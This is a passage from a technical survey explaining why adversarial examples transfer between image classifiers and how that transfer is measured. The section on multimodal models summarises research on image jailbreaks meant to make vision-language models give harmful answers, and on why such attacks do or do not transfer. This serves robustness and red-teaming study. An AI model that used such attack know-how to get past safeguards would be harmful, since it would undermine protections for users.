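With two classes, for example, the usual loss is log(1 + eˢ), where s is the wrong class's score minus the right one's. Suppose s starts at −4, and perturbing one region adds 2 to it while perturbing another adds 3, whether or not the other region is perturbed. The loss is 0.02 with neither region perturbed, 0.13 with only the first, 0.31 with only the second and 1.31 with both. The interaction in the scores is zero, but in the loss it is 1.31 − 0.13 − 0.31 + 0.02 = 0.89.

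The 2020 experiments used the gap between scores as the payoff, rather than the loss. Under the assumptions of the 2022 proofs, that gap would show no interactions unless the wrong class with the highest score changed. The proofs and the 2020 correlation therefore concern different sources of interaction.

Zhang and colleagues connect interactions with transfer by assuming, without proof, that different networks recognise a given class by similar features but usually disagree about which wrong class is second most likely. Suppose the source model ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat. An attack will then push the image towards "dog", which helps little against a target model that ranks "horse" second. If the source model rates several similar animals about equally, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which should work on both networks.

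They prove that balanced predictions of this kind also lead to smaller interactions, at least for single-step attacks. In this argument, the balanced predictions produce both the small interactions and the better transfer, so small interactions would be a sign that a perturbation will transfer, but not necessarily the reason.

### Interactions as an account of robustness

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, used interactions to study why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their players are regions of the image, not of the perturbation. When a region is absent from the team, they replace it with its average value over many images. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class.

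Ren and colleagues compared clean and adversarial images at each order of interaction. Low-order interactions measure how two regions combine when most of the image is hidden, and high-order ones measure how they combine when most of it is visible. In a normally trained ResNet-18, attacks changed the low-order interactions only a little, but at an order of 95% of the regions they lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059. Ren and colleagues concluded that attacks mainly disrupt complex patterns that extend over much of the image.

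A simpler explanation of this result is that measuring a low-order interaction hides most of the image, and with it most of the perturbation. The attacker also designed the perturbation to work on the complete image, so its effect should be greatest when nearly all of the image is visible. Ren and colleagues themselves attribute the sensitivity of high-order interactions partly to the larger number of perturbed pixels around each pair. The measurements show where the effect appears, but not that complexity makes patterns fragile.

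In adversarially trained networks, low and middle orders accounted for more of the attack's effect. To explain this, Ren and colleagues measured how consistently a pair of regions supports or opposes a class. They divided the absolute value of the pair's average interaction by the average absolute value of its interactions. The ratio is 1 if the pair's interactions in three contexts are 2, 2 and 2, and 0 if they are 2, −2 and 0.

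Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders. The researchers infer that the small patterns in these networks are more specific to one class, which makes it harder for an attacker to combine them into a false object. For example, local patterns that clearly indicate a peacock are hard to assemble into a bicycle. This account is consistent with the claim by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks rely on different features, but the researchers add that these features are mostly local shapes rather than the outline of the whole object.

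They also tested whether removing high-order interactions corrects the classification of adversarial examples. They deleted random pixels from misclassified images and filled the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels. With 30% of the pixels deleted, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 44.1% of the images correctly again. Masking one large square that covered a quarter of the image corrected only 7.1%. But they had stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so the images were probably just across the decision boundary. Replacing pixels with local averages also removes part of the perturbation, while a large square hides part of the object. The difference between the two methods could therefore arise even if high-order interactions play no special role.

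### Splitting a perturbation into components

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for groups of perturbed pixels that work as units. They began with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly merged neighbouring groups that interacted strongly, either positively or negatively. The resulting components often did not match recognisable parts of the picture. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, some hair and other areas with no obvious meaning.

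In normally trained ResNets, between 56% and 69% of the components lay mainly on the object rather than the background, depending on the network and dataset, compared with between 79% and 90% in adversarially trained ones. Components that mainly lowered the true class's score, rather than raising the target class's, were also more common in the adversarially trained networks in all six comparisons.

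This supports the view that adversarially trained networks rely more on the object, but it does not favour interactions over other explanations, because a network that had stopped using faint background patterns would give the same result. Wang, Lin and colleagues say they aim to explain how perturbed pixels interact, which they contrast with earlier work on why adversarial examples exist.

### A reversal between two networks

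The studies of interactions described so far all come from one research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, applied the method to more kinds of network, including vision transformers. They compared the convolutional network ResNet-18 with the transformer Swin-T.

For each network, they made adversarial examples from ImageNet photographs. At each order of interaction, they split these examples at the median into images with high and low interactions, then compared how often each half fooled other networks. The images with higher high-order interactions transferred better when the source network was ResNet-18 but worse when it was Swin-T.

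Sumiyasu and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that attacks on convolutional networks mostly change fine detail, while attacks on transformers change more of the coarse structure. If the difference is real, no single rule about high-order interactions can predict transfer for both kinds of network.

The result does not directly refute the 2020 hypothesis, because the two studies measured different things. The 2020 study removed parts of the perturbation and used a payoff that rises as the attack succeeds. Sumiyasu and colleagues removed parts of the image and used a payoff that rises with the network's confidence in the true class. A positive interaction in one study therefore corresponds roughly to a negative interaction in the other. If the studies differed only in this sign, the result for ResNet-18 would agree with the 2020 hypothesis and the result for Swin-T would contradict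 it.

The evidence for a reversal is also weak. The study used 50 photographs, about 25 in each half, so one image could change a success rate by about four percentage points. The other target models were also unbalanced, since three of the four for ResNet-18 were convolutional networks like it, while all four for Swin-T were convolutional. The reversal may partly reflect the difference between transfer within a family of networks and transfer between families.

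Their other measurements show why the sign matters. In clean images, the strength of the interactions was similar across four networks, but their signed values differed. In adversarial images, ResNet-18 had strongly negative interactions at high orders, whereas Swin-T's shifted only slightly. The researchers suggest that this reflects Swin-T's greater robustness. At a perturbation budget of 0.5/255, their attack succeeded on 76.7% of images against Swin-T and 92.4% against ResNet-18. At 4/255 it succeeded on every image against both, so Swin-T's advantage is limited to very small perturbations.

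### Sampling and baselines

No one can calculate these interactions exactly for every pixel. Even if we divide an image into a grid of 16 by 16 regions, as most of the studies do, each pair of regions has 2²⁵⁴ possible sets of other regions around it. Wang, Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by proving that the average over all pairs has a simple form:

average I(i, j) = [1/(n − 1)] · average over i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i alone) + v(none)]

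For 256 regions, this takes only 514 evaluations of the network, which makes it practical to include the average in an attack. But strong positive and negative interactions can cancel, so an average near zero does not mean that the regions act independently.

The shortcut does not give the interaction at each order, so researchers have to sample. Sumiyasu and colleagues sampled 200 of the 32,640 possible pairs of regions in each image, and 100 sets of other regions for each pair. They also required the two regions in a pair to be within two grid squares of each other. Even their high-order interactions therefore describe how nearby regions combine when the rest of the image is visible, not how distant ones do.

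The result also depends on the baseline, which is what replaces an absent region. In the transfer studies, an absent region is left unperturbed, so every test image is a natural photograph with part of a small perturbation added. When Ren and colleagues replace most of an image with average values, the input is very unlike a photograph. The network's output may then depend on how it processes unfamiliar images as well as on how the two regions combine. The replacement also removes the object along with the perturbation, which makes the results harder to compare with those of the transfer studies.

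### Attacker against defender

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a game in which an attacker and a defender each add a small perturbation to the input of a fixed two-class classifier f. The sign of f(x) gives the label. Pal and Vidal prove that a simple attack and a random defence form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other.

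The attack is the fast gradient method, the L2 counterpart of the fast gradient sign method. It moves the input by the full budget ε straight towards the decision boundary:

a(x) = −ε · sign(f(x)) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

The defence draws its perturbation uniformly at random from an allowed set. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, but *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) points out that the term usually means something else. In the usual method, a classifier combines its predictions for many noisy copies of an input.

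The result depends on two main assumptions. The classifier must be linear within a distance of 2ε from the input, which is as far as the two perturbations together can move it. If the attacker adds a and the defender adds r, the score is then:

f(x + a + r) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·a + ∇f(x)·r

The attacker controls only the middle term, which the defender's choice does not affect, so the most damaging a is the same against every defence. This is why the gradient direction is the attacker's best response. The other assumption is that both sides choose at the same time, so the defender cannot compute a correction from the altered image. Under this restriction, uniform random noise is a best response to the attack, though a defender who moves second could do better.

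Local linearity is doubtful at the perturbation budgets that researchers usually test. The assumption also removes the interactions in the team game, because in a linear region the combined effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects.

The theorem takes the classifier and its decision boundary as given. If the boundary is close to an input, the theorem identifies the best way to push the input across. The same strategies still form an equilibrium when no allowed perturbation can reach the boundary, and so no adversarial example exists for that input. The theorem therefore cannot explain why training leaves the boundary so close to natural images. It also doesn't explain why another network would make the same mistake, because the game has only one classifier.

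## Explanations specific to transfer

Researchers first proposed non-robust features and superposition to explain why a single network is vulnerable, but both could also explain transfer. Other researchers have compared pairs of models.

### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted the independent directions that lead from an image to an error. They reasoned that the more of these directions a model has, the more likely it is to share some with another model.

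Their method treats the loss as linear near the image. If g is the input gradient, a perturbation r raises the loss by r·g. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖, for a perturbation pointing straight along g. Suppose the model makes an error once the loss has risen by γ. If γ is smaller than ε‖g‖, directions that lean only partly towards g will also work. The lean they need is:

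α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a component of at least α along the gradient, because the squares of a unit vector's components along perpendicular directions add up to no more than 1. If an attack along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as necessary, α is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. The table gives averages for two pairs of networks.

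| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations from the same subspace that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations from the same subspace that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives only the larger figure, about 25 dimensions. The convolutional networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers, shared about two dimensions. All the directions partly align with the same gradient, so the count measures how far an attacker can deviate from one effective direction rather than the number of separate weaknesses in a network.

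### Distances between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. From test images, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, or a random input with a different label. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer together than the image was to the source model's boundary. The main exception was when the source model was a support vector machine, which had much larger gaps between its boundary and those of other models in the adversarial direction.

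Between two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations hardly transferred while enlarged ones did. A perturbation that stops just past the source's boundary can fall short of the target's, but one of length 5 usually crosses both.

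When the target was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew only to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary, but they tested an early form of the training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a stronger attack, and it resisted nearly all transferred examples.

Saying that two models' decision boundaries are close in the adversarial direction is almost the same as saying that adversarial examples transfer between them, so it does not explain transfer. A further experiment suggests that the data are a cause. Tramèr and colleagues shifted every 3 and 7 in MNIST towards the other class by a distance of 4, along the direction between the two class averages, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional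 one. They proved that a model must misclassify some inputs shifted this way if its internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages. The convolutional network, whose accuracy fell least, did not meet this condition.

They then built a task in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic classifier can identify the digit by multiplying the two values, but a linear classifier cannot use them. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between these two kinds of classifier. On the altered digits, small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those made for one did not fool the other.

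Serban and colleagues summarise this work by saying that transfer would be impossible if models learned distinct features with robust properties. The altered digits show that the features need not be robust to prevent transfer. An attacker could easily reverse the quadratic classifier's feature, but transfer still failed because the two classifiers relied on different features.

### Proofs for simple classifiers

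Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that all linear classifiers that fit the same training set share an adversarial direction. It comes from the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the examples are xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, its weights are:

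w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and constant b, that labels every training example correctly. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive for every example, and so:

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

The constant b makes no difference because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Moving an image along w* therefore raises the score of every such classifier, and moving it the other way lowers the score. A long enough step changes the label. Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data. Their result covers most of the examples in both samples.

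They also studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative weights in the output layer. In these networks, one of the two classes occupies a convex region, which has no dents or holes. Let A be a training image inside this region and B a training image of the other class. Moving far enough in the direction from A to B leads out of the region from any starting point inside it. If a path in that direction stayed inside forever, then by convexity the parallel path from A would too, but that path passes through B, which is outside. The same direction can therefore be used to change the classification of images in A's class on every such network that classifies A and B correctly.

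The proofs put no limit on the size of the perturbation. Following the direction from A leads to B, which is a real member of the other class and not an adversarial example. The shared direction also comes from the training data, whereas an attacker normally follows the source model's gradient, so two models can share adversarial directions without the attacker's perturbation following any of them. Charles and colleagues point out that the weight vector of one linear classifier may be useless against another.

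### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage the source's gradient does to the target. Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss at the same image. If both losses are nearly linear there, the best perturbation against the source within an L2 budget of ε is εgₛ/‖gₛ‖. It raises the target's loss by:

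ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ, where cos θ = (gₛ·gₜ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gₜ‖)

The length of the target's gradient, ‖gₜ‖, measures the target's own vulnerability. The cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients measures their alignment, and equals the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. The length of the source's gradient cancels out.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. A direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 10 = 5. A source with gradient (4, 3) has an alignment of (24 + 24)/(5 × 10) = 0.96 with the target, and its perturbation, (0.4, 0.3), raises the target's loss by 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. If the source's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the effects of the two pixel changes cancel and the target's loss does not change. If the target's gradient is (3, 4), the first source is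 equally well aligned with it, but the loss rises by only 2.4 because this target is half as sensitive.

Because images have thousands of dimensions, even weak alignment between the source and target models' gradients is useful to an attacker. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target's gradient. A source gradient with a cosine of 0.2 is therefore about ten times as effective as random noise of the same size.

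Demontis and colleagues add a factor that is not in the formula, the complexity of the source model. They use complexity to mean how flexibly a model can fit its training data, and they controlled it mainly by penalising large weights. The loss of a complex source can have bumps that depend on its particular training set, and an attack with many steps may stop at one of them. They measured this dependence by training the source on ten different training sets and calculating how much its loss varied at the same input.

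They tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate training sets for source and target. Within each learning algorithm, the simpler version was harder to fool as a target and, on average, made a better source. Alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one. Experiments on detecting Android malware gave broadly similar results.

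Charles and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about complexity. They suggest that adversarial examples made on more complex models are more likely to transfer. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines (SVMs) on random samples of MNIST. Examples made on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did, while examples made on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than noise did. However, this compares two different kinds of classifier, and Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only within one learning algorithm, so both findings could be right.

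Gradient alignment also cannot explain every case of transfer. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees and has no useful gradient, yet small perturbations made on other models fooled the random forests in the digit experiment. One tree checked whether an input value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust on the malware task, where the attacker could change only a few features and so was unlikely to affect every tree.

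### The same mistake or a different one

Alignment predicts how much the target's loss rises, but not which wrong label the target outputs. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues took images that both models classified correctly and made adversarial examples that fooled the source. If the source classifies a cat as a dog, the target can classify it correctly, make the same mistake, or make a different one, such as classifying it as a frog.

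In three ten-class datasets, most adversarial examples that transferred caused the target model to make the same mistake as the source model. Across pairs of models, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall fooling rate. The rate of same mistakes was also higher when the two models' boundaries were close together by Tramèr and colleagues' measure. The matching mistakes support the idea that models share features associated with particular classes, because if the perturbations merely damaged the image, the target's errors should be spread over the other nine classes.

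Different mistakes were less common, but they occurred even between very similar models. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, about 20% of attacks of one targeted type caused different mistakes in two networks with the same design and starting weights. Larger perturbations made models share the same mistake more often but did not make different mistakes less frequent.

Waseda and colleagues extend Ilyas and colleagues' account of shared non-robust features to explain why two networks fooled by the same perturbation can predict different labels. A perturbation may contain faint features of both dogs and frogs. If one network gives more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features, the first predicts "dog" and the second predicts "frog".

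To test this, they perturbed each training image so that one network classified it as one randomly chosen class and a second network classified it as another. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using either the first or the second class as the label, and tested them on clean images. For two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, the new networks scored between 50% and 59%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained useful information about both classes.

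The result was less consistent when the two attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. With the VGG-16's classes as labels, a new VGG-16 scored 71.0% but a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2%, no better than guessing. Goh's objection to random labels also applies, since some of the information may come from traces of robust features. Because the attack targeted two classes, the experiment shows that one perturbation can contain features of both, but not that ordinary adversarial examples do.

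If models weigh features differently, a perturbation made on several models at once should contain mainly features they agree on. Waseda and colleagues made 5,000 targeted examples on a ResNet-18 alone and 5,000 more on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, then tried both sets on a VGG-16. Same mistakes rose from 426 with the first set to 842 with the second, while different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the second set fooled the ResNet-18 less often. Among the examples that did fool it, same mistakes rose from 9% to 28%, and different mistakes also rose, from 5% to 7%. The experiment supports the explanation of same mistakes better than the explanation of different ones.

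### Smoothness and flat minima

Demontis and colleagues' simpler sources also had smoother losses. Adversarial training also makes a network's output change more gradually, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that examples made on adversarially trained sources transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, although transfer eventually fell as the training perturbations grew. The paper attributes the improvement to robust features, which it argues are more universal than non-robust ones, but smoother gradients would also be expected to improve transfer.

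Flat-minima explanations hold that an adversarial example transfers better when the risk is smooth around the point where the attack ends. Risk here means the degree to which the example fails to fool a model, so the attacker wants it to be low. Suppose two examples have zero risk on the source model, but moving them a distance t raises the risk of the first to 100t² and that of the second to only t². If the target model's risk has the same shape but is shifted by 0.1, the first example has a risk of 1 on the target and the second a risk of 0.01. The second transfers better because it lies in a flatter minimum. Low curvature of this kind is closely related to the weak interactions between perturbed regions that Wang, Ren and colleagues linked to transfer.

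Researchers had designed attacks around this idea for several years with little theory behind them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derived a bound for it. They consider a whole distribution of possible source models and another of possible target models, and write Rₛ(x) and Rₜ(x) for the average risk of an adversarial example x over each. By definition:

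Rₜ(x) = Rₛ(x) + [Rₜ(x) − Rₛ(x)]

The term in brackets is the transfer gap. Bounding both parts gives:

Rₜ(x) ≤ measured source risk + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + sampling error

The measured source risk is the average over the models the attacker has. Sharpness is the most this average can rise if x moves by up to ρ. D measures how differently source and target models respond to adversarial examples with a source risk of at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ must jointly satisfy a condition.

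The proof assumes that the attacker's models are independent draws from the source distribution and that one common set of parameters can describe all models, whatever their design. The bound holds only with a chosen probability, because the attacker might draw an unrepresentative set of models.

The sharpness term in this bound limits only the difference between the attacker's own models and other models from the source distribution, so flatness does not close the gap between source and target. D contains everything that separates a source such as a ResNet from a target such as a vision transformer, and the attacker cannot measure it without access to the target models. In the simplest version, where risks lie between 0 and 1, D is the largest transfer gap of any example with a low source risk, so by definition no such example has a larger gap.

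The sampling error can also be too large for the bound to be informative. For CIFAR-10 images, ten source models and a radius ρ numerically equal to the perturbation budget, the error is about 8, while risk cannot exceed 1. A larger radius reduces this error but increases the sharpness term. The stronger evidence for flatness is experimental. Zheng and colleagues designed an attack that searches for flat minima over a varied set of source models, and it transferred better than 23 earlier attacks. Flatness and variety each contributed to the improvement.

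*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) analyses targeted transfer, in which the attacked model must give one chosen wrong label, by comparing real classifiers with an imaginary ideal one. It assumes that, on average, real classifiers depart from the ideal by no more than a fixed amount. If the ideal classifier clearly favours the chosen class, most real ones should too. But an image that the ideal classifier assigns to that class really does resemble it, so the theory suits images with visible content from the chosen class better than images with a faint perturbation.

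### Limited transfer between multimodal models

In a common design for vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small connector converts these into a form a language model can process. Adversarial images transfer much less reliably between these models than between image classifiers.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models, looking for images that would make a model give harmful answers. The images always worked on the models they were made for, even when an image was made for eight models at once, but had little or no effect on others. Transfer did not improve when the source and target had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images partly transferred between nearly identical models, such as two that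 differed only in some extra training data, but less so as one of the models was trained further. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this to a difference between attacking a model's input and attacking its internal representation. Suppose a network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is its weights. A second network rotates this representation, and its weights compensate exactly for the rotation. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ directly to each representation, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

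In two dimensions, if w and δ are both (1, 0), the first network's output changes by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1) and the second network's output does not change. If Q is a half turn, the second network's output changes by −1, so the attack moves it in the wrong direction. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the typical effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first, or just over 1% when H is 4,096.

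Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They also found that perturbations of the input worked almost as well on the other networks as on the source network, while perturbations of an internal layer mostly did not transfer. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not diverged much by that layer.

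They argue that the language model inside a vision-language model receives an image through the encoder and connector, so the image is more like an internal perturbation than an input. This would explain why sharing an encoder is not enough for attacks to transfer, since two models can connect the same encoder to their language models in different ways. They also found that adversarial text could transfer, which the language model receives directly. Adversarial images transferred when the two models' representations after the connector were closely aligned.

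However, the proof does not fully explain poor transfer between vision-language models, because the attacker still changes pixels, which are an input to the complete model. Two models that computed exactly the same function would share every adversarial image, so poor transfer also requires the complete models to respond differently to the same pixels.

Some of these differences arise in the vision encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different encoders treat different regions of the same image as important, so a perturbation made for one may miss the regions that matter to another. The important regions also differed between an encoder running alone and the full model generating an answer. Different training objectives may also weaken transfer between encoders, as Li and colleagues found for image networks.

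*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of encoder largely determines transfer. Adversarial images transferred well between models whose encoders belonged to the same family, but poorly between families, even when the language model was the same. This seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared encoder does not help, but the two studies defined success differently. In the 2026 experiments, any wrong caption or answer counted, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed the model to produce a particular kind of response. Corrupting the encoder's output may be enough for the first goal but not the second.

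Even targeted attacks, which aim to produce a specific response, can transfer between models with similar encoders. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which repeated earlier experiments on vision-language models, found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between such models, for example from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, and that results varied widely between other models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) later reported highly transferable attacks on leading multimodal models, so the earlier failures to transfer were partly due to the attacks that researchers tried.

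## How transfer is measured

Studies of vision-language models reached different conclusions about transfer partly because they counted success differently. The goal of an attack on an image classifier is clear, but researchers still divide by different totals when calculating success rates, allow different perturbations and choose different target models. Gu and colleagues list four measures of transfer: the fooling rate, the rank of the true class, and two that compare how far and in which direction the models' outputs move.

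### The fooling rate and its denominator

The fooling rate is Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. If 200 examples fool the source and 80 of them also fool the target, the fooling rate is 40%. Other researchers report an attack success rate, which divides the number of examples that fool the target by the number of images attacked, whether or not the attack worked on the source. Gu and colleagues use Q/P in their formula, but in their glossary they describe the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies.

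The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose researchers attack 1,000 images with two methods. Method A fools the source model on 200 images and the target model on 80 of those, while method B fools the source on all 1,000 and the target on 300. Among the examples that fool the source, A has the higher fooling rate, 40% against 30%. But if A's other 800 examples fool neither model, its success rate over all 1,000 images is only 8%, against 30% for B.

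*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses Q/P and reports a similar result. With ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as the target, an attack that penalises interactions had a fooling rate of 66.3%, compared with 62.0% for an attack with momentum. However, the first attack fooled the source on only 92.8% of the images, while the momentum attack fooled it on nearly all of them. As a share of all images, the examples that fooled both networks were 61.6% for the first attack and 61.9% for the momentum attack.

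Both rates can also include mistakes that the attack did not cause. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 photographs that four ordinary networks classified correctly. One of its adversarially trained targets got 22.2% of these photographs wrong before any attack, and 22.1% wrong after projected gradient descent on another network. The attack therefore had a "success rate" of 22% even though it did not increase the target's error rate.

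### Rank, size and direction

The fooling rate does not record how badly the target fails. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, therefore proposed the interest class rank:

rank = 1 + number of classes that score higher than the class of interest

In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the class of interest is the true class. If 19 classes score higher than "cat" on a picture of a cat, the rank is 20. The fooling rate would count this the same as a rank of 2. In a targeted attack, the class of interest is the chosen wrong label, and a lower rank is better for the attacker.

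With ResNet-50 as the source, 20 small steps pushed the true class to an average rank of about 15 out of 1,000 on other networks. With larger steps, the average rank was about 40. The true class therefore often stays among the target's top-ranked classes. The average can hide failed attacks, though, since ranks of 1 and 29 also average 15, and a rank of 1 means the target still chose the true class. Ranks also don't measure how far apart the scores are.

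Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, wanted to know whether adversarial transfer predicts how well a model can be adapted to a new task. Their first measure compares a transferred attack with a direct one:

α₁ = ℓ(f(x), f(x + dₛ)) / ℓ(f(x), f(x + dₜ))

Here f is the target model, dₛ is a perturbation made on the source model, and dₜ is one made on the target within the same budget. The loss ℓ measures how far the target's output moves from its output on the clean image. If the transferred attack causes a loss of 1.2 and the direct attack causes a loss of 3.0, α₁ is 1.2/3.0 = 0.4. For nearly linear models, α₁ is closely related to gradient alignment.

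α₁ is a ratio of two losses, so a value of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of examples transfer, although Liang and colleagues describe it as showing how often an attack transfers. Losses of 0.012 and 0.030 give a value of 0.4 even if neither attack changed a label.

Their second measure is about direction. Let u be the direction in which a perturbation made on the source moves the source's output, and v the direction in which it moves the target's, both scaled to length 1. Then:

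α₂ = ‖E[u vᵀ]‖

The product u vᵀ is a table of each component of u multiplied by each component of v. E averages these tables over all images, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose there are two images and each model has two outputs. The source's output moves by (1, 0) for the first image and (−1, 0) for the second. If the target's output moves by (0, 1) and then (0, −1), the two tables are the same and α₂ is 1. If it moves by (0, 1) both times, the tables cancel and α₂ is 0. So α₂ can be high even when the two models' outputs move in different directions, as long as those directions change together from image to image. This means α₂ can be used to compare models that have different sets of labels.

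It also makes α₂ hard to interpret as a measure of similarity. If half the perturbations move a model's output by (1, 0) and half by (0, 1), the model scores only 0.71 when compared with itself. α₂ also ignores the size of each change, so a negligible change counts as much as a large one.

### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Most comparisons of transfer allow perturbations with an L-infinity norm of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for testing robustness on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues found that larger limits usually increased transfer but also changed the ranking of the methods. The interaction penalty was an exception: its examples transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255.

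Two attacks with the same budget may also use different amounts of it. Judging from the image-quality scores that Zhao and colleagues report, projected gradient descent typically changes each pixel value by about 10 brightness steps, the momentum attack by nearly 15, and CDA, which trains a second network to generate perturbations, by almost 16. By most of their measures, nearly all of the 23 transfer attacks they tested were more visible than projected gradient descent. Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of images and rated the attacks with generator networks as the most visible. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already added a measure of visual similarity to the norm for this reason.

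Not every improvement in transfer comes from larger perturbations. The diverse inputs method (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the image before each step, changes pixels by about as much as projected gradient descent does. With ResNet-50 as the source model, it raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.0%.

Perturbation size may explain why attacks with many small steps transfer worse than a single large one, a result researchers usually attribute to overfitting. They commonly set the number of steps to the perturbation budget divided by the step size. A pixel then reaches the full budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, so the many-step perturbation ends up smaller. When Zhang and colleagues ran the many-step attack for longer, its perturbations grew and it transferred better than the single-step attack. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses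 the common setting, with ten steps of 1.6/255. They report average success rates of 27.7% for the many-step attack and 30.3% for the single-step one, and attribute the difference to overfitting.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Wang and colleagues tested several methods as both untargeted and targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with ResNet-50 as the source. Their published averages include ResNet-50, where most attacks succeed almost every time, so the table excludes it and averages over the other seven networks and five defences.

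| Method | What it does to the image or network | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Applies random transformations and random perturbations | 90.4% | 33.8% |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 72.9% | 17.4% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 71.9% | 17.2% |
| STM | Mixes in a copy in another artistic style | 70.9% | 10.7% |

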